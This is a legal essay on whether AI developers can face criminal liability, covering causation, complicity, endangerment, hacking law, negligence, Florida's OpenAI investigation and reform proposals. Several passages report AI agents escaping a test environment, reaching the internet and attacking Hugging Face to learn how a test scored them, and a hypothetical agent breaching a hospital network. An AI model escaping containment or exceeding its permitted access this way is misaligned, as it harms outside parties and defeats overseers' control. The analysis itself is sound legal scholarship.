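The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two states of mind that a civil court may hardly need to distinguish. In a criminal trial, however, an executive who ignored the signs may be reckless, while one who missed them is negligent at most. "Foreseeable" raises the same problem, because it describes what a sensible person would have expected, whether or not anybody at OpenAI did expect it.

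OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Bonta presents this as a sign of alarming gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, but it would help OpenAI in a criminal trial, where a defence lawyer would present it as evidence that nobody was aware.

The allegation that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous comes closer to what a prosecutor needs. But the danger depended on two facts, that the models could hack and that the test environment would not hold them. OpenAI's own account suggests that different people knew each fact. Some staff had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, while the leaders of the response to the July outage did not yet know about the board when the evaluations restarted. As in Joan and Omar's case, a prosecutor would have to find someone who had connected the two facts before the restart. The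 company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade would not prove that anyone had, since they were about AI in general.

Better evidence might exist inside the company. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The case for awareness would be much stronger if one of those researchers had told the person who approved the July tests that unmonitored agents might escape and attack someone, and that person had understood the warning. The figure of more than 80 losses of control would also be stronger evidence if executives had known of many of them by early July. If OpenAI counted them in a review afterwards, the figure is evidence only of what the company learned later.

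The September incident raises fewer of these problems, because by then everyone at OpenAI knew that its agents could escape. Prosecutors would still have to ask what the people responsible knew during those two hours. If an automatic monitor raised the alarm but no human read it, the alarm would not show that anyone was aware.

Prosecutors would also need a crime that fits. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, so manslaughter does not apply. California has no general offence of reckless endangerment, and in states that have one, prosecutors would have to prove a danger of death or serious injury, which data theft alone does not establish. Bonta's 2026 warning of future attacks on hospitals and power grids does not prove that anybody was in such danger in July. The main federal hacking statute punishes some reckless damage to computers, but only if the defendant intentionally gained access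 without permission, and no human at OpenAI appears to have intended that.

If prosecutors found a suitable offence, they would have to prove every part of it beyond reasonable doubt, including that the tests were unjustifiable.

The civil case may still help a criminal one. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, thinks a fuller account of what happened could emerge in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The state complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a grand jury demanded the internal messages, OpenAI could not withhold them by claiming a privilege against self-incrimination, because American companies have none. But its executives could refuse to testify about what they were thinking when they read the messages.

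## Harm that comes through a user or an autonomous agent

To convict an executive of manslaughter, prosecutors must prove both that she was aware of the danger and that her decision caused somebody's death. An AI model rarely kills anyone directly. More often, a user decides to commit a crime with its help, or an agent does something nobody asked it to do.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Under section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code, conduct causes a result only if the result would not have happened without it. This requirement, called factual causation, can be strict. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after a long binge on several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Medical experts said the heroin had contributed to his death but could not say that he would have lived without it. The Supreme Court held that a contribution was not enough under a federal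 statute that sets a minimum sentence of 20 years when death "results from" a drug.

In the earlier three-stage example, an attacker had a 1 in 2,000 chance of success without the model and a 1 in 8 chance with it. If he uses the model and succeeds, there is at most a 0.4% chance that he would have succeeded unaided (0.0005 ÷ 0.125 = 0.004). That should satisfy most juries that he would have failed unaided. The defence would do better to argue that he would otherwise have used a rival's equally capable model.

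Criminal courts don't usually excuse a defendant because someone else would have caused the same harm. A gunman cannot defend himself by showing that a second gunman was waiting round the corner, because he caused the death that happened. The same reasoning should apply to a developer who argues that the attacker could have used a rival's model, provided the attacker relied on the developer's. If the attacker only asked it questions whose answers he already knew, the model made no difference.

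### When a user's choice breaks the chain

A factual cause can still be too remote to count in law, most often because another person chose to do the harm. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a dealer prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the dealer's manslaughter conviction because the man had made a free and informed decision to inject. If an adult freely used an AI model to attack a hospital, English courts would probably reason the same way and find that the model's developer had not legally caused the deaths, however clearly the developer foresaw the attack.

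American courts vary more, but many ask whether the other person's act was reasonably foreseeable. In *Commonwealth v. Atencio* (1963), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter convictions of two men who had played Russian roulette with a friend, although the friend pulled the trigger himself. The Model Penal Code has no special rule for other people's choices. Its only test is whether the result was "too remote or accidental" to bear on the defendant's liability. New Jersey copied this wording but added that the result must not be too "dependent on another's volitional act", which gives a defendant there an extra argument.

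Even a deliberate murder doesn't always break the chain of causation. In November 2021, 15-year-old Ethan Crumbley shot dead four students at a Michigan high school with a pistol his parents had bought him days earlier. On the morning of the shooting, the school showed his parents a violent drawing he had made, and they did not take him home. The Michigan Court of Appeals let the case against them go to trial in 2023 because a jury could find that the shooting was reasonably foreseeable. In 2024, juries convicted both parents of involuntary manslaughter.

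A prosecutor could use the Crumbley case against an AI developer, but the parents in that case knew a great deal about one boy, while a developer with millions of users may know that a few are probably dangerous without knowing which. On the other hand, if the main reason a release was reckless is that criminals would use the model to kill people, it seems perverse to excuse the developer because a criminal did. American civil courts often accept that argument, but criminal courts are warier of it because it could make a manufacturer of knives or cars answerable for murders committed with its products.

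### When nobody directed the agent

Suppose instead that a company asks an AI agent to collect some public statistics about hospitals. The agent finds one hospital's website too slow, so it breaks into the hospital's network to get the figures faster and disables the patient monitors, though nobody wanted this to happen.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot make the kind of free choice that broke the chain of causation in *Kennedy*. Courts have long taken the same approach when harm passes through a person who isn't responsible for it. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of poison and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave some to the baby, who died. The judges upheld the mother's murder conviction although the boy had acted entirely on his own initiative. Likewise, the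 owner in *People v. Knoller* was criminally liable even though her dogs attacked on their own initiative.

The company chose to ask for the statistics, but it had no idea that doing so would set off an attack, so its request would not break the chain of causation either. The request might break the chain if the company had switched off the developer's safeguards after reading a warning about them.

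When a user's choice breaks the chain of causation, courts hold the user responsible for that choice. They cannot punish an AI agent, so the same reasoning does not make an agent an intervening actor, even if it is highly intelligent and its maker did not choose its plan. Developers are still not guilty by default, because the harm may be too remote or accidental if the agent's behaviour was bizarre enough.

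Causation is easier for prosecutors to prove when nobody directed the agent, but awareness is often harder. Everyone knows that criminals misuse tools, but before July 2026 an executive might never have imagined that agents would attack an outside company to learn how a test scored them. ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026) reports that California's Attorney General called that attack "completely foreseeable" in a press statement. Even if it was foreseeable, that would not prove that anybody had foreseen it.

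### Foreseeing one danger and causing another

Nora, one of the three executives in an earlier example, released a model although she realised that its combined abilities would let an amateur attack a hospital. Suppose no amateur ever does, but a skilled criminal uses the model only to find a flaw in a hospital's software. He writes the attack himself and carries it out without further help, and several patients die.

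Nora was reckless about death, and these patients would have lived if she had not released the model. But suppose she believed that a model that could only find flaws had a 0.1% chance of leading to a death. Hospitals urgently needed such a model to repair their systems, which justified that risk. Adding the ability to exploit the flaws raised the risk to 2%, which was not justified. The deaths resulted from the model's ability to find flaws, which she was justified in releasing, and the added ability that made her reckless played no part in them.

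Under most accounts of causation, she would not be responsible for those deaths, because what made her conduct wrong played no part in them. A man who hands a loaded gun to a small child is reckless because the child might shoot somebody. If the child drops the gun and breaks a toe, his recklessness about shooting did not cause the injury. In *R v Dalloway* (1847), a man drove a cart without holding the reins and ran over a child who had darted into the road. The judge told the jury to convict him only if he could have saved the child by using the reins.

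A prosecutor might answer that Dalloway could easily have held the reins, whereas Nora may have had no way to remove one ability from the model and keep the other. If so, her only lawful option was not to release the model, and the patients would have survived. The UK Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *R v Hughes* (2013). Hughes was driving faultlessly, but without insurance or a full licence, when a man who had taken heroin swerved into his van and died. Although Hughes should not have been on the road, the Court held that he had not caused the death, because nothing was wrong with his driving.

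The Model Penal Code is more helpful to the prosecutor. For crimes of recklessness, section 2.03(3) requires that the result be within the risk the defendant was aware of, or else involve the same kind of harm and not be too remote or accidental. Nora foresaw deaths after a cyberattack on a hospital, and that is what happened, so a jury could convict her under this section.

The answer depends partly on how the risk is described. The skilled criminal's attack matches what Nora foresaw if that was "an attack on a hospital", but not if it was "an attack by an amateur". Michael Moore has criticised tests of this kind because their results depend so heavily on the description. They would also have an odd result for Una, who believed that her model was dangerous but couldn't say how. Nearly any death would match such a vague fear, so she would be easier to convict than Nora. It is better to ask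 what made the release unjustifiable and whether the deaths resulted from that. On this approach, neither woman is guilty of manslaughter if the harm came only from an ability that she could justifiably have released on its own.

### What would show that the combination mattered

If Nora's company hosts the model, its logs may show whether the criminal asked only for a list of flaws or whether the model found a flaw, exploited it and kept going overnight. With open weights, investigators would need the criminal's own computer for that evidence.

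Logs alone may not be enough, because an attacker can use an ability that he didn't need. Investigators could therefore have a person of similar skill repeat the attack on a copy of the hospital's network, with and without the model's ability to write attack code. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts succeed with the full model and 4 of 100 when it can only find flaws. If those rates are accurate, at least 90% of the attacks that succeeded with the full model would have failed without its ability to write attack code, since (40 − 4) ÷ 40 = 0.9.

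That figure would easily be enough to win a civil case, but it leaves a 10% doubt that a criminal jury might think reasonable. The test would also have to use the right version of the model, because AISI found that two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview performed differently on the same ranges. Evidence about the attacker could remove much of the remaining doubt. If he had never written code, it is hard to believe he could have done the rest alone.

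If a developer had run such comparisons before release, the prosecution's case would have been easier to prove, but the developer would also have been much better able to fix the model.

### Endangering people without hurting them

The offence of reckless endangerment avoids these problems because it doesn't require a result. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code applies to a person who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Nora could be guilty of it on the day of the release, whichever ability a criminal later used and even if nobody attacked a hospital. Some states have a more serious version of this misdemeanour. In New York it becomes a felony if the defendant shows depraved indifference to human life and creates a grave risk of death.

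Most prosecutions involve danger to people nearby, such as bystanders when somebody fires a gun in the street. An AI release instead spreads risk over strangers. If a release creates a 2% chance that one of 2 million hospital patients will die, each patient faces a risk of 1 in 100 million, which is less than the risk of a short car journey.

A defence lawyer would argue that the release endangers nobody in particular, and that "another person" means an actual person whom the prosecution can show was in danger. She could add that the danger depends on what some unknown user later decides to do, and that courts should resolve real doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

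The argument about small individual risks can't be right as it stands. If a man poisons one bottle of water in a warehouse of 10,000, each customer faces a risk of only 1 in 10,000, but somebody will almost certainly drink the poison. It would be absurd to acquit him because he didn't know who would drink it. The relevant risk is the chance of harming anyone at all, which for the release is 2%.

The argument about users is stronger. Once the poisoner has acted, a victim only has to drink the water, whereas a hosted model may be harmless until a criminal uses it. But the words "may place" seem broad enough to include danger from other people. Someone who left a crate of grenades in a school playground, for example, would surely be endangering the children. New York's statute lacks those words and requires a "substantial risk" of serious injury, so a defendant there has more room to argue that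 the danger was too indirect.

Section 220.2 of the Code also makes it a crime to recklessly create a risk of catastrophe by using fire, explosives or other dangerous means, which include "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". A defence lawyer could argue that this separate offence shows the drafters did not expect ordinary endangerment to cover such cases. In states that adopted a similar offence, such as Pennsylvania, prosecutors could charge it, but they would have to persuade a court that software belongs in the same list as floods, avalanches and poison gas. A court could plausibly accept that for a model that can shut down hospitals, though no developer could have been sure in advance that it would.

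### Computer-crime offences

If an agent steals data and nobody is in physical danger, prosecutors might use the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030. The statute covers recklessly causing damage, but only if the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization.

| Provision | What the defendant must do intentionally or knowingly | State of mind about damage |
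|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and so obtain information | No damage required |
| § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send a program, code or command | Intentional |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation | Reckless |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation | None required |

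The maximum sentence for intentional damage under § 1030(a)(5)(A) rises to life in prison if the offender also recklessly causes a death. This higher maximum can therefore apply to a hacker who recklessly causes a death, but not to a reckless developer that never meant to damage anything.

The case most like the Hugging Face incident is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He wanted to expose weaknesses in network security. He had tried to stop the program from copying itself too often, but he misjudged the rate, and it crashed computers across the country. He argued that he had not intended any damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute at the time required intent only for the unauthorised access.

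Morris's program, like the agents in July 2026, did much more than its maker had planned. But Morris wanted it to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it meant its agents to stay isolated. A manager who suspected that the agents might escape was perhaps reckless about the access, but that is not enough under any row of the table. Her position would be much worse if she had watched them break into another company and told them to carry on.

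A customer who uses a model to hack gains access himself, and his own intention satisfies the statute. The developer is guilty only if it was the customer's accomplice.

### Complicity

The general federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2, makes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a crime punishable as if he had committed it. That wording specifies no state of mind. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend to help bring about the crime, and that someone who takes part knowing the whole plan in advance has that intention. Section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code likewise requires a purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence.

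Most developers sell models to make money and do not want their users to kill anyone. *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) shows how far a similar position protects a manufacturer. Mexico claimed in a civil suit that American gun makers had aided and abetted illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Supreme Court, applying criminal principles of complicity, unanimously held that Mexico had alleged too little, because a manufacturer does not join in its customers' crimes merely by being indifferent to them.

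Under the Code, an accomplice to a crime defined by its result need not have intended that result, but must have intended the conduct that caused it. A passenger who urges a driver to race through a town can be an accomplice to manslaughter if a pedestrian dies, because he wanted the driver to race and was reckless about the death. A developer that never wanted a user to attack a hospital has no comparable purpose on which a jury could base accomplice liability.

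Some legislatures have filled part of the gap with lesser offences. New York Penal Law § 115.00 punishes a person who provides the means for a crime "believing it probable" that he is aiding someone who intends to commit it. That might cover an employee who read a user's plan to attack a hospital and kept answering the user's questions, but it would not easily cover an executive who believed only that some user would eventually have such a plan.

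Requiring purpose for accomplice liability is sensible because an accomplice is guilty of the main crime itself. If recklessness were enough, an executive who thought that one user in ten million might commit murder could be guilty of murder too, as could the people who sold that user a car or a phone. Recklessness fits better with an offence that describes the executive's own conduct, such as endangerment.

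### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida is nevertheless investigating whether OpenAI was complicit in a shooting at Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people and wounded six others on 17 April 2025. The state's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, announced the criminal investigation in April 2026, after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, who is awaiting trial for the shooting.

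Prosecutors believe the chatbot advised Ikner on guns, ammunition, and when and where he would find the most potential victims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Florida’s attorney general launches criminal probe into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* describes messages from the hours before the attack, including questions about suicide, when the student union was busiest, and how many victims it usually takes to attract media attention.

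The Florida Attorney General's Office gives the legal theory in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Under section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be a principal, as responsible as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if the chatbot were a person, "they would be charged as a principal in first-degree murder" (quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*).

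The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a person who answered those questions one after another would probably have guessed what Ikner was planning, while ChatGPT has no guilty mind that a court could attribute to OpenAI. The company says it identified his account only after the shooting. Florida's standard jury instruction requires a principal to have consciously intended the crime to happen, and nothing the state has made public suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended a shooting.

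Uthmeier also describes the inquiry more broadly in Fox Business' *Florida launches criminal probe into whether chatbot aided suspect*, where he promises to look at "who knew what, designed what or should have done more". These are very different degrees of fault, and a person who merely should have done more is at most negligent. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that the state may be looking for evidence that OpenAI knew criminal use was likely or consciously ignored clear risks. Such evidence would fit recklessness better than complicity. Florida could instead consider manslaughter by culpable negligence, which does not require an intention to kill, but prosecutors would have to prove that OpenAI caused the deaths even though the gunman chose to shoot.

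The state's subpoena suggests this broader inquiry. It covers OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats and on reporting possible crimes to the police. It also covers organisational charts and lists of ChatGPT staff on three dates, which could help prosecutors find someone whose state of mind counts. The published list of requests does not include capability tests, so the investigation seems to be about how OpenAI handled dangerous users rather than whether it assessed the model properly before release.

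OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual answers widely available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. She also said the company had shared information with the police on its own initiative and was still cooperating.

Her reply is partly an argument about causation. Ikner could have found the information elsewhere, though that doesn't prove he would have. Investigators say he used his stepmother's former service weapon, so advice about which gun to choose may have made little difference, while advice about when to find a crowd might have made more. She also treats each answer separately. Any student might ask when the union is busy, but the question looks different beside one about how many victims attract attention.

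If the alleged fault was a failure to notice this pattern, prosecutors would have to show what noticing it would have changed. If ChatGPT had refused to answer, Ikner might have used a search engine. A call to the police might have stopped him, but failing to call them is an omission, and OpenAI would be liable for it only if it had a duty to act. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in one of the civil suits over the shooting, the company argues that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned. No judge appears to have ruled on the point. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still asking a federal court to dismiss the victims' amended claims in late November 2026.

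By early December, there were no public reports that Florida had charged OpenAI or any of its staff, or that it had closed its criminal investigation. Uthmeier's office said the investigation was continuing when he brought a separate civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman in June (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). It was still under way on 8 September, when he proposed new penalties for chatbot companies (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*).

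Some of the evidence may first come out at Ikner's trial, which is due to begin on 8 June 2027. In October his lawyers asked the state to disclose whatever it had obtained from the investigation into ChatGPT, including anything that might help him on guilt or sentence (WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*). They may want to argue that the chatbot influenced him. Prosecutors who want to convict both Ikner and OpenAI would have to explain how the company shares the blame without making him seem less responsible.

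## Offences that do not depend on what the developer foresaw

A law that punishes only people who are aware of a risk gives developers a reason not to look for risks. Colin, one of the three executives in an earlier example, read good component test results and sincerely concluded that his company's model was safe. If he had also paid for an end-to-end test in which the model shut down a simulated hospital network, and had released the model anyway, prosecutors would have a dated report showing that he knew of the risk. Because he never ran the test, he is negligent at most. Legislators could respond with offences that do not require awareness, or with a legal duty to run the test.

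### The incentive not to test

In 2017, the legal scholar Rebecca Williams warned a House of Lords committee that there was "a great incentive" to avoid finding out what a machine-learning system is doing, because people can deny more when they know less. Giannini and Kwik (2023) quote her warning in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, a comparison of criminal laws on AI.

Civil suits also tempt developers not to test. Ramakrishnan explains that a company which investigates its products produces evidence that people who may sue it can use to show that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. Proof that the company knew can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Carmakers and chemical companies face this temptation too, but regulators can make them run tests, file reports or recall products. Ramakrishnan thinks the lack of a comparable regime for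 AI gives a selfish developer even more reason not to test.

Developers can reply that test results also protect them. The family of Adam Raine, a teenage boy who killed himself, allege in a civil suit that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. But a company gains the least from testing a model it suspects will fail, even though testing that model would benefit the public most.

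A bad result also creates no legal risk for a developer that acts on it. If Colin would have cancelled the release after a bad result, he had no reason to fear prosecution. This answers most of the objection for a conscientious company. But the test might reveal that a model already on sale has the same dangerous combination, forcing the company to withdraw it or knowingly keep selling it. The result might also be ambiguous. If the model succeeds in one attempt out of ten and the engineers then add safeguards, an executive has to decide whether the remaining risk is substantial, and a jury may later disagree with her.

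Ignorance also gives less legal protection than it seems to. An executive who knows that nobody has tested the combination, and thinks it could well be lethal, is already aware of a substantial risk, and in some cases she may be wilfully blind. Outside testers such as AISI may also discover what the company did not want to know. But none of this applies to Colin, who honestly drew the wrong conclusion from real evidence.

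### Criminal negligence

The simplest alternative is negligent homicide, which is already an offence in most American states. Under the Model Penal Code, it carries up to five years in prison, half the maximum for manslaughter. Prosecutors would have to prove that Colin's failure to notice the risk was gross, but they would not have to prove what he was thinking.

Giannini and Kwik doubt that negligence works well for AI. They describe "negligence failures", in which a system causes harm but nobody counts as careless under the usual tests, because the system was too unpredictable or too many people helped to build it. In one of their examples, a developer knows that his product may malfunction in some unidentified situations, and releases it anyway to save time. Courts could ask whether he should have foreseen the particular accident, the type of harm, or merely that something might go wrong.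 If they required the particular accident, almost no developer would be guilty. A vague sense of danger is not enough for negligence, just as it is not enough for recklessness.

It is sensible to ask whether the developer should have foreseen the type of harm that occurred. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes a similar rule in American civil law, where the precise manner of an injury does not matter if the developer should have foreseen its general nature. Colin's prosecutors could therefore argue that a reasonable executive would have realised that an amateur might use the model to attack a hospital, without having to show that he should have predicted which flaws it would exploit.

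Giannini and Kwik add that if a system is so complex and opaque that no reasonable person could have known of the risk, even a negligence charge fails. This would not help Colin much, because a developer can run an end-to-end test without understanding the model's inner workings. AISI, for example, let Claude Mythos Preview try to take over a simulated network and found that it could.

Negligence offences weaken a developer's incentive not to test, because skipping an obvious test may itself be the gross failure. Some incentive remains, because a developer who released a system after a bad test result would face the more serious charge of manslaughter instead of negligent homicide.

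Liability also depends on how courts define reasonable care. Choi says a reasonable developer must know commonly used techniques but need not adopt cutting-edge research. He thinks that while AI practices are changing quickly, a more lenient standard may suit them better. Courts apply this standard to doctors and lawyers, and it protects anyone who follows an established school of practice, even a minority one. Under it, Colin could defend himself by showing that a respectable group of developers also relied on component tests. That would be too generous, because developers would be deciding whether they had to run a test that costs them time and money.

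### Strict liability offences

A strict liability offence requires no mental element for at least part of the offence. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes such offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. He is worried about agents that hire people through gig-work websites. An agent with a lawful task might steal something to complete it and pay a courier to deliver the parcel. The user asked for nothing illegal, the courier did not know what was in the parcel, and the agent is not a legal person, so nobody has a guilty mind.

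American courts are wary of strict criminal liability. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined it to public-welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), for example, the Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president over adulterated and mislabelled drugs the company had shipped. Prosecutors did not have to show that he knew about them.

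If it were an offence to cause a death with an AI model, Colin's company would be guilty, but so would a company that had run every test anyone could think of. A developer would benefit from testing only if it helped prevent the death. Choi makes a similar point about civil law. Strict liability is supposed to make the party with better information use it, but if developers do not know how to avoid the harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability only adds a penalty.

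Strict liability would work better for failing to test a model than for the harm the model causes. Legislators could make it an offence to release a model above a certain capability without an end-to-end test, whatever the executives believed about its safety. Slabe accepts strict liability for breaches of this kind, such as releasing a model without a required audit. Developers would know in advance how to comply, and prosecutors could bring charges before anyone died.

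### Failing to prevent harm

Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia, mainly proposes making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent its AI system from causing serious harm. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed the system, and that the system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence could cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face if the harm was great enough. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

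Slabe adapts this from section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which makes a large organisation guilty if somebody associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves on the balance of probabilities that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe's offence goes further because it requires only harm, whereas the British offence requires a person to have dishonestly committed fraud.

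Slabe considers a simpler reform by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat an AI system like an employee, so that its actions counted as the company's. Slabe objects that the company's precautions would then make no difference to its guilt. Courts would also have to infer a guilty state of mind from patterns in the system's behaviour, which could be difficult and expensive to prove.

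Under Slabe's offence, Colin's company would have to explain to a jury why it never tested the whole model. The proposal's main advantage over recklessness is that the company could not improve its position by staying ignorant, because its best defence would be a record of sensible tests and of what it did about the results. Colin himself would still have some reason to avoid the test, since he could face a manslaughter charge if he went ahead with the release after a bad result. The company should therefore not let him alone decide whether to test.

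The burden of proof is the most controversial part. Slabe admits that his offence is, in substance, negligence with the burden reversed. Jurors who thought it exactly as likely as not that the precautions were reasonable would have to convict. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make a defendant prove a defence that did not negate any element of the crime, so Congress could probably write the offence this way. The practical argument for reversing the burden is that the company has the test results and knows why it chose those tests. This argument is much weaker when the penalty is prison for a person rather than a fine for a company.

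### Florida's proposal

In September 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier, whose office is already investigating OpenAI, called for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots aid or abet crimes. According to Infobae's *Florida impulsa sanciones penales contra empresas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), he argued that although nobody can charge a chatbot, the state can charge the corporation that designed it, trained it and collected the subscription.

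The proposal would cover any company with "practical control" over the design, training, deployment or safety settings of a product, as CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports. A convicted company could face large fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of its business in the state. Infobae adds that the proposal extends to social media platforms that use chatbots. Such a platform may have bought the model from someone else and never seen the model's test results.

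Uthmeier had not drafted a bill when he announced the plan, and legislators will not consider one before March 2027 unless the governor calls a special session. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* reports that he had not explained what legal standard would apply or how prosecutors would decide whether a chatbot had "participated" in a crime.

What prosecutors must prove matters more than the list of penalties. If they had to prove that somebody at the company intended to help the criminal, the new law would add little except penalties to Florida's existing law on accomplices. If they had to prove only that the chatbot helped, it would be a strict liability offence that could close a company's business in the state. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier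 asked how aware executives were of the crimes, which suggests that he thinks awareness is relevant. But he was talking about his office's inquiries, and the bill may not require proof of awareness.

### Duties to test and report

Two states have instead passed laws that, according to Ramakrishnan, require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The protocols must address dangers including an AI system that acts on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

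The penalties in both laws are civil, so breaking either law cannot lead to prison or a criminal record. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The laws apply before anyone is hurt, but they let developers decide much of what they must do. In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If Colin's company had promised end-to-end tests in its framework and skipped them, it would have broken the law on the day of the release. But it could have followed its framework by promising only component tests and running them, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less.

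The reporting duties also have gaps. Slabe cites a Lawfare analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face incident. In California, for example, a loss of control over a model is reportable on that ground only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would require incident reports and independent audits.

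Slabe thinks better reporting is worthwhile but objects that it cannot mark conduct as wrongful. This undervalues reporting, because a reporting duty can supply the awareness that a prosecution for recklessness needs. If the law makes a company run a test and makes a named executive sign the result, she can no longer say that she did not know the result.

| Approach | What the state must prove | Who is liable | Treatment of an untested lethal combination |
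|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal negligence | A gross failure to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Individuals and companies | Guilty if missing the danger was a gross failure |
| Strict liability for harm | The harm and its connection to the developer | Whoever the statute names | Guilty, whatever tests the developer ran |
| Slabe's failure to prevent harm | Serious harm from a system that the company developed and deployed | The company | Guilty unless the company proves that its precautions were reasonable |
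| Florida's proposal | Undecided | Companies that own, control or distribute the product | Unclear |
| California and New York laws | Breach of a duty such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident | Large developers, with civil penalties only | Usually no breach unless the developer had promised the test |

### Singapore, France and Britain

Self-driving cars are the main reason legislators have had to decide who is to blame when a machine fails in a way nobody predicted. Giannini and Kwik compare three answers.

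In 2018 a Singapore government committee proposed two offences covering AI systems of every kind, each with a maximum of a year in prison and a fine of 5,000 Singapore dollars. The first would punish anyone who rashly, negligently or knowingly makes, alters or uses a computer program in a way that endangers others, even if nobody is hurt. The second would apply to anyone who has a program in their care that is likely to cause injury, danger or "annoyance to the public" and knowingly fails to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Giannini and Kwik read the second offence as covering somebody who did not realise that the program was dangerous, and they think it goes too far.

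The meaning of "likely" is also a serious problem for combined capabilities. In the three-stage example, an attacker who used the model at every stage succeeded one time in eight. Any one attacker is therefore unlikely to succeed, but if 50 people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. A court would have to decide whether to assess the probability for one attack or for all of them together.

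A later report from the Singapore Academy of Law suggested borrowing from workplace safety law instead. Employers must already take whatever measures are reasonably practicable to avoid harm, and a similar duty could fall on whoever is best placed to control an AI system. This is close to Slabe's idea, but the offence would not require a disaster to have occurred.

In 2021 France changed its road law so that a driver is not criminally liable for what the car does while an automated system is properly in control. The manufacturer is liable instead for unintentional deaths and injuries during that time, but only if prosecutors establish fault under the ordinary criminal code. Applied to Colin's company, the same rule would settle who the defendant was, but prosecutors would still have to prove that skipping the test was a fault.

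In 2022 the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland recommended that a regulator authorise each self-driving feature before anyone uses it. The applicant would have to show that the feature can drive safely and legally without human monitoring. Once an authorised feature was switched on, the person in the driving seat would have immunity for how the car drives. Parliament adopted much of this scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

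The Commissions also proposed offences based on what they called a duty of candour. A company would commit a crime by withholding safety information from the regulator or misrepresenting it. Senior managers who consented to this could also be guilty, as could the person who signed the safety case. The offence would be more serious if somebody then died or was seriously injured. Giannini and Kwik think these offences deal fairly well with the problem of blaming people far removed from a crash, because each person answers for something she did in her own job.

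Under such a law, Colin could be convicted if he had signed a safety case that hid the lack of an end-to-end test. Prosecutors would not have to prove that he foresaw a death. But he would have committed no offence if the regulator had asked only for component results and he had supplied them honestly.

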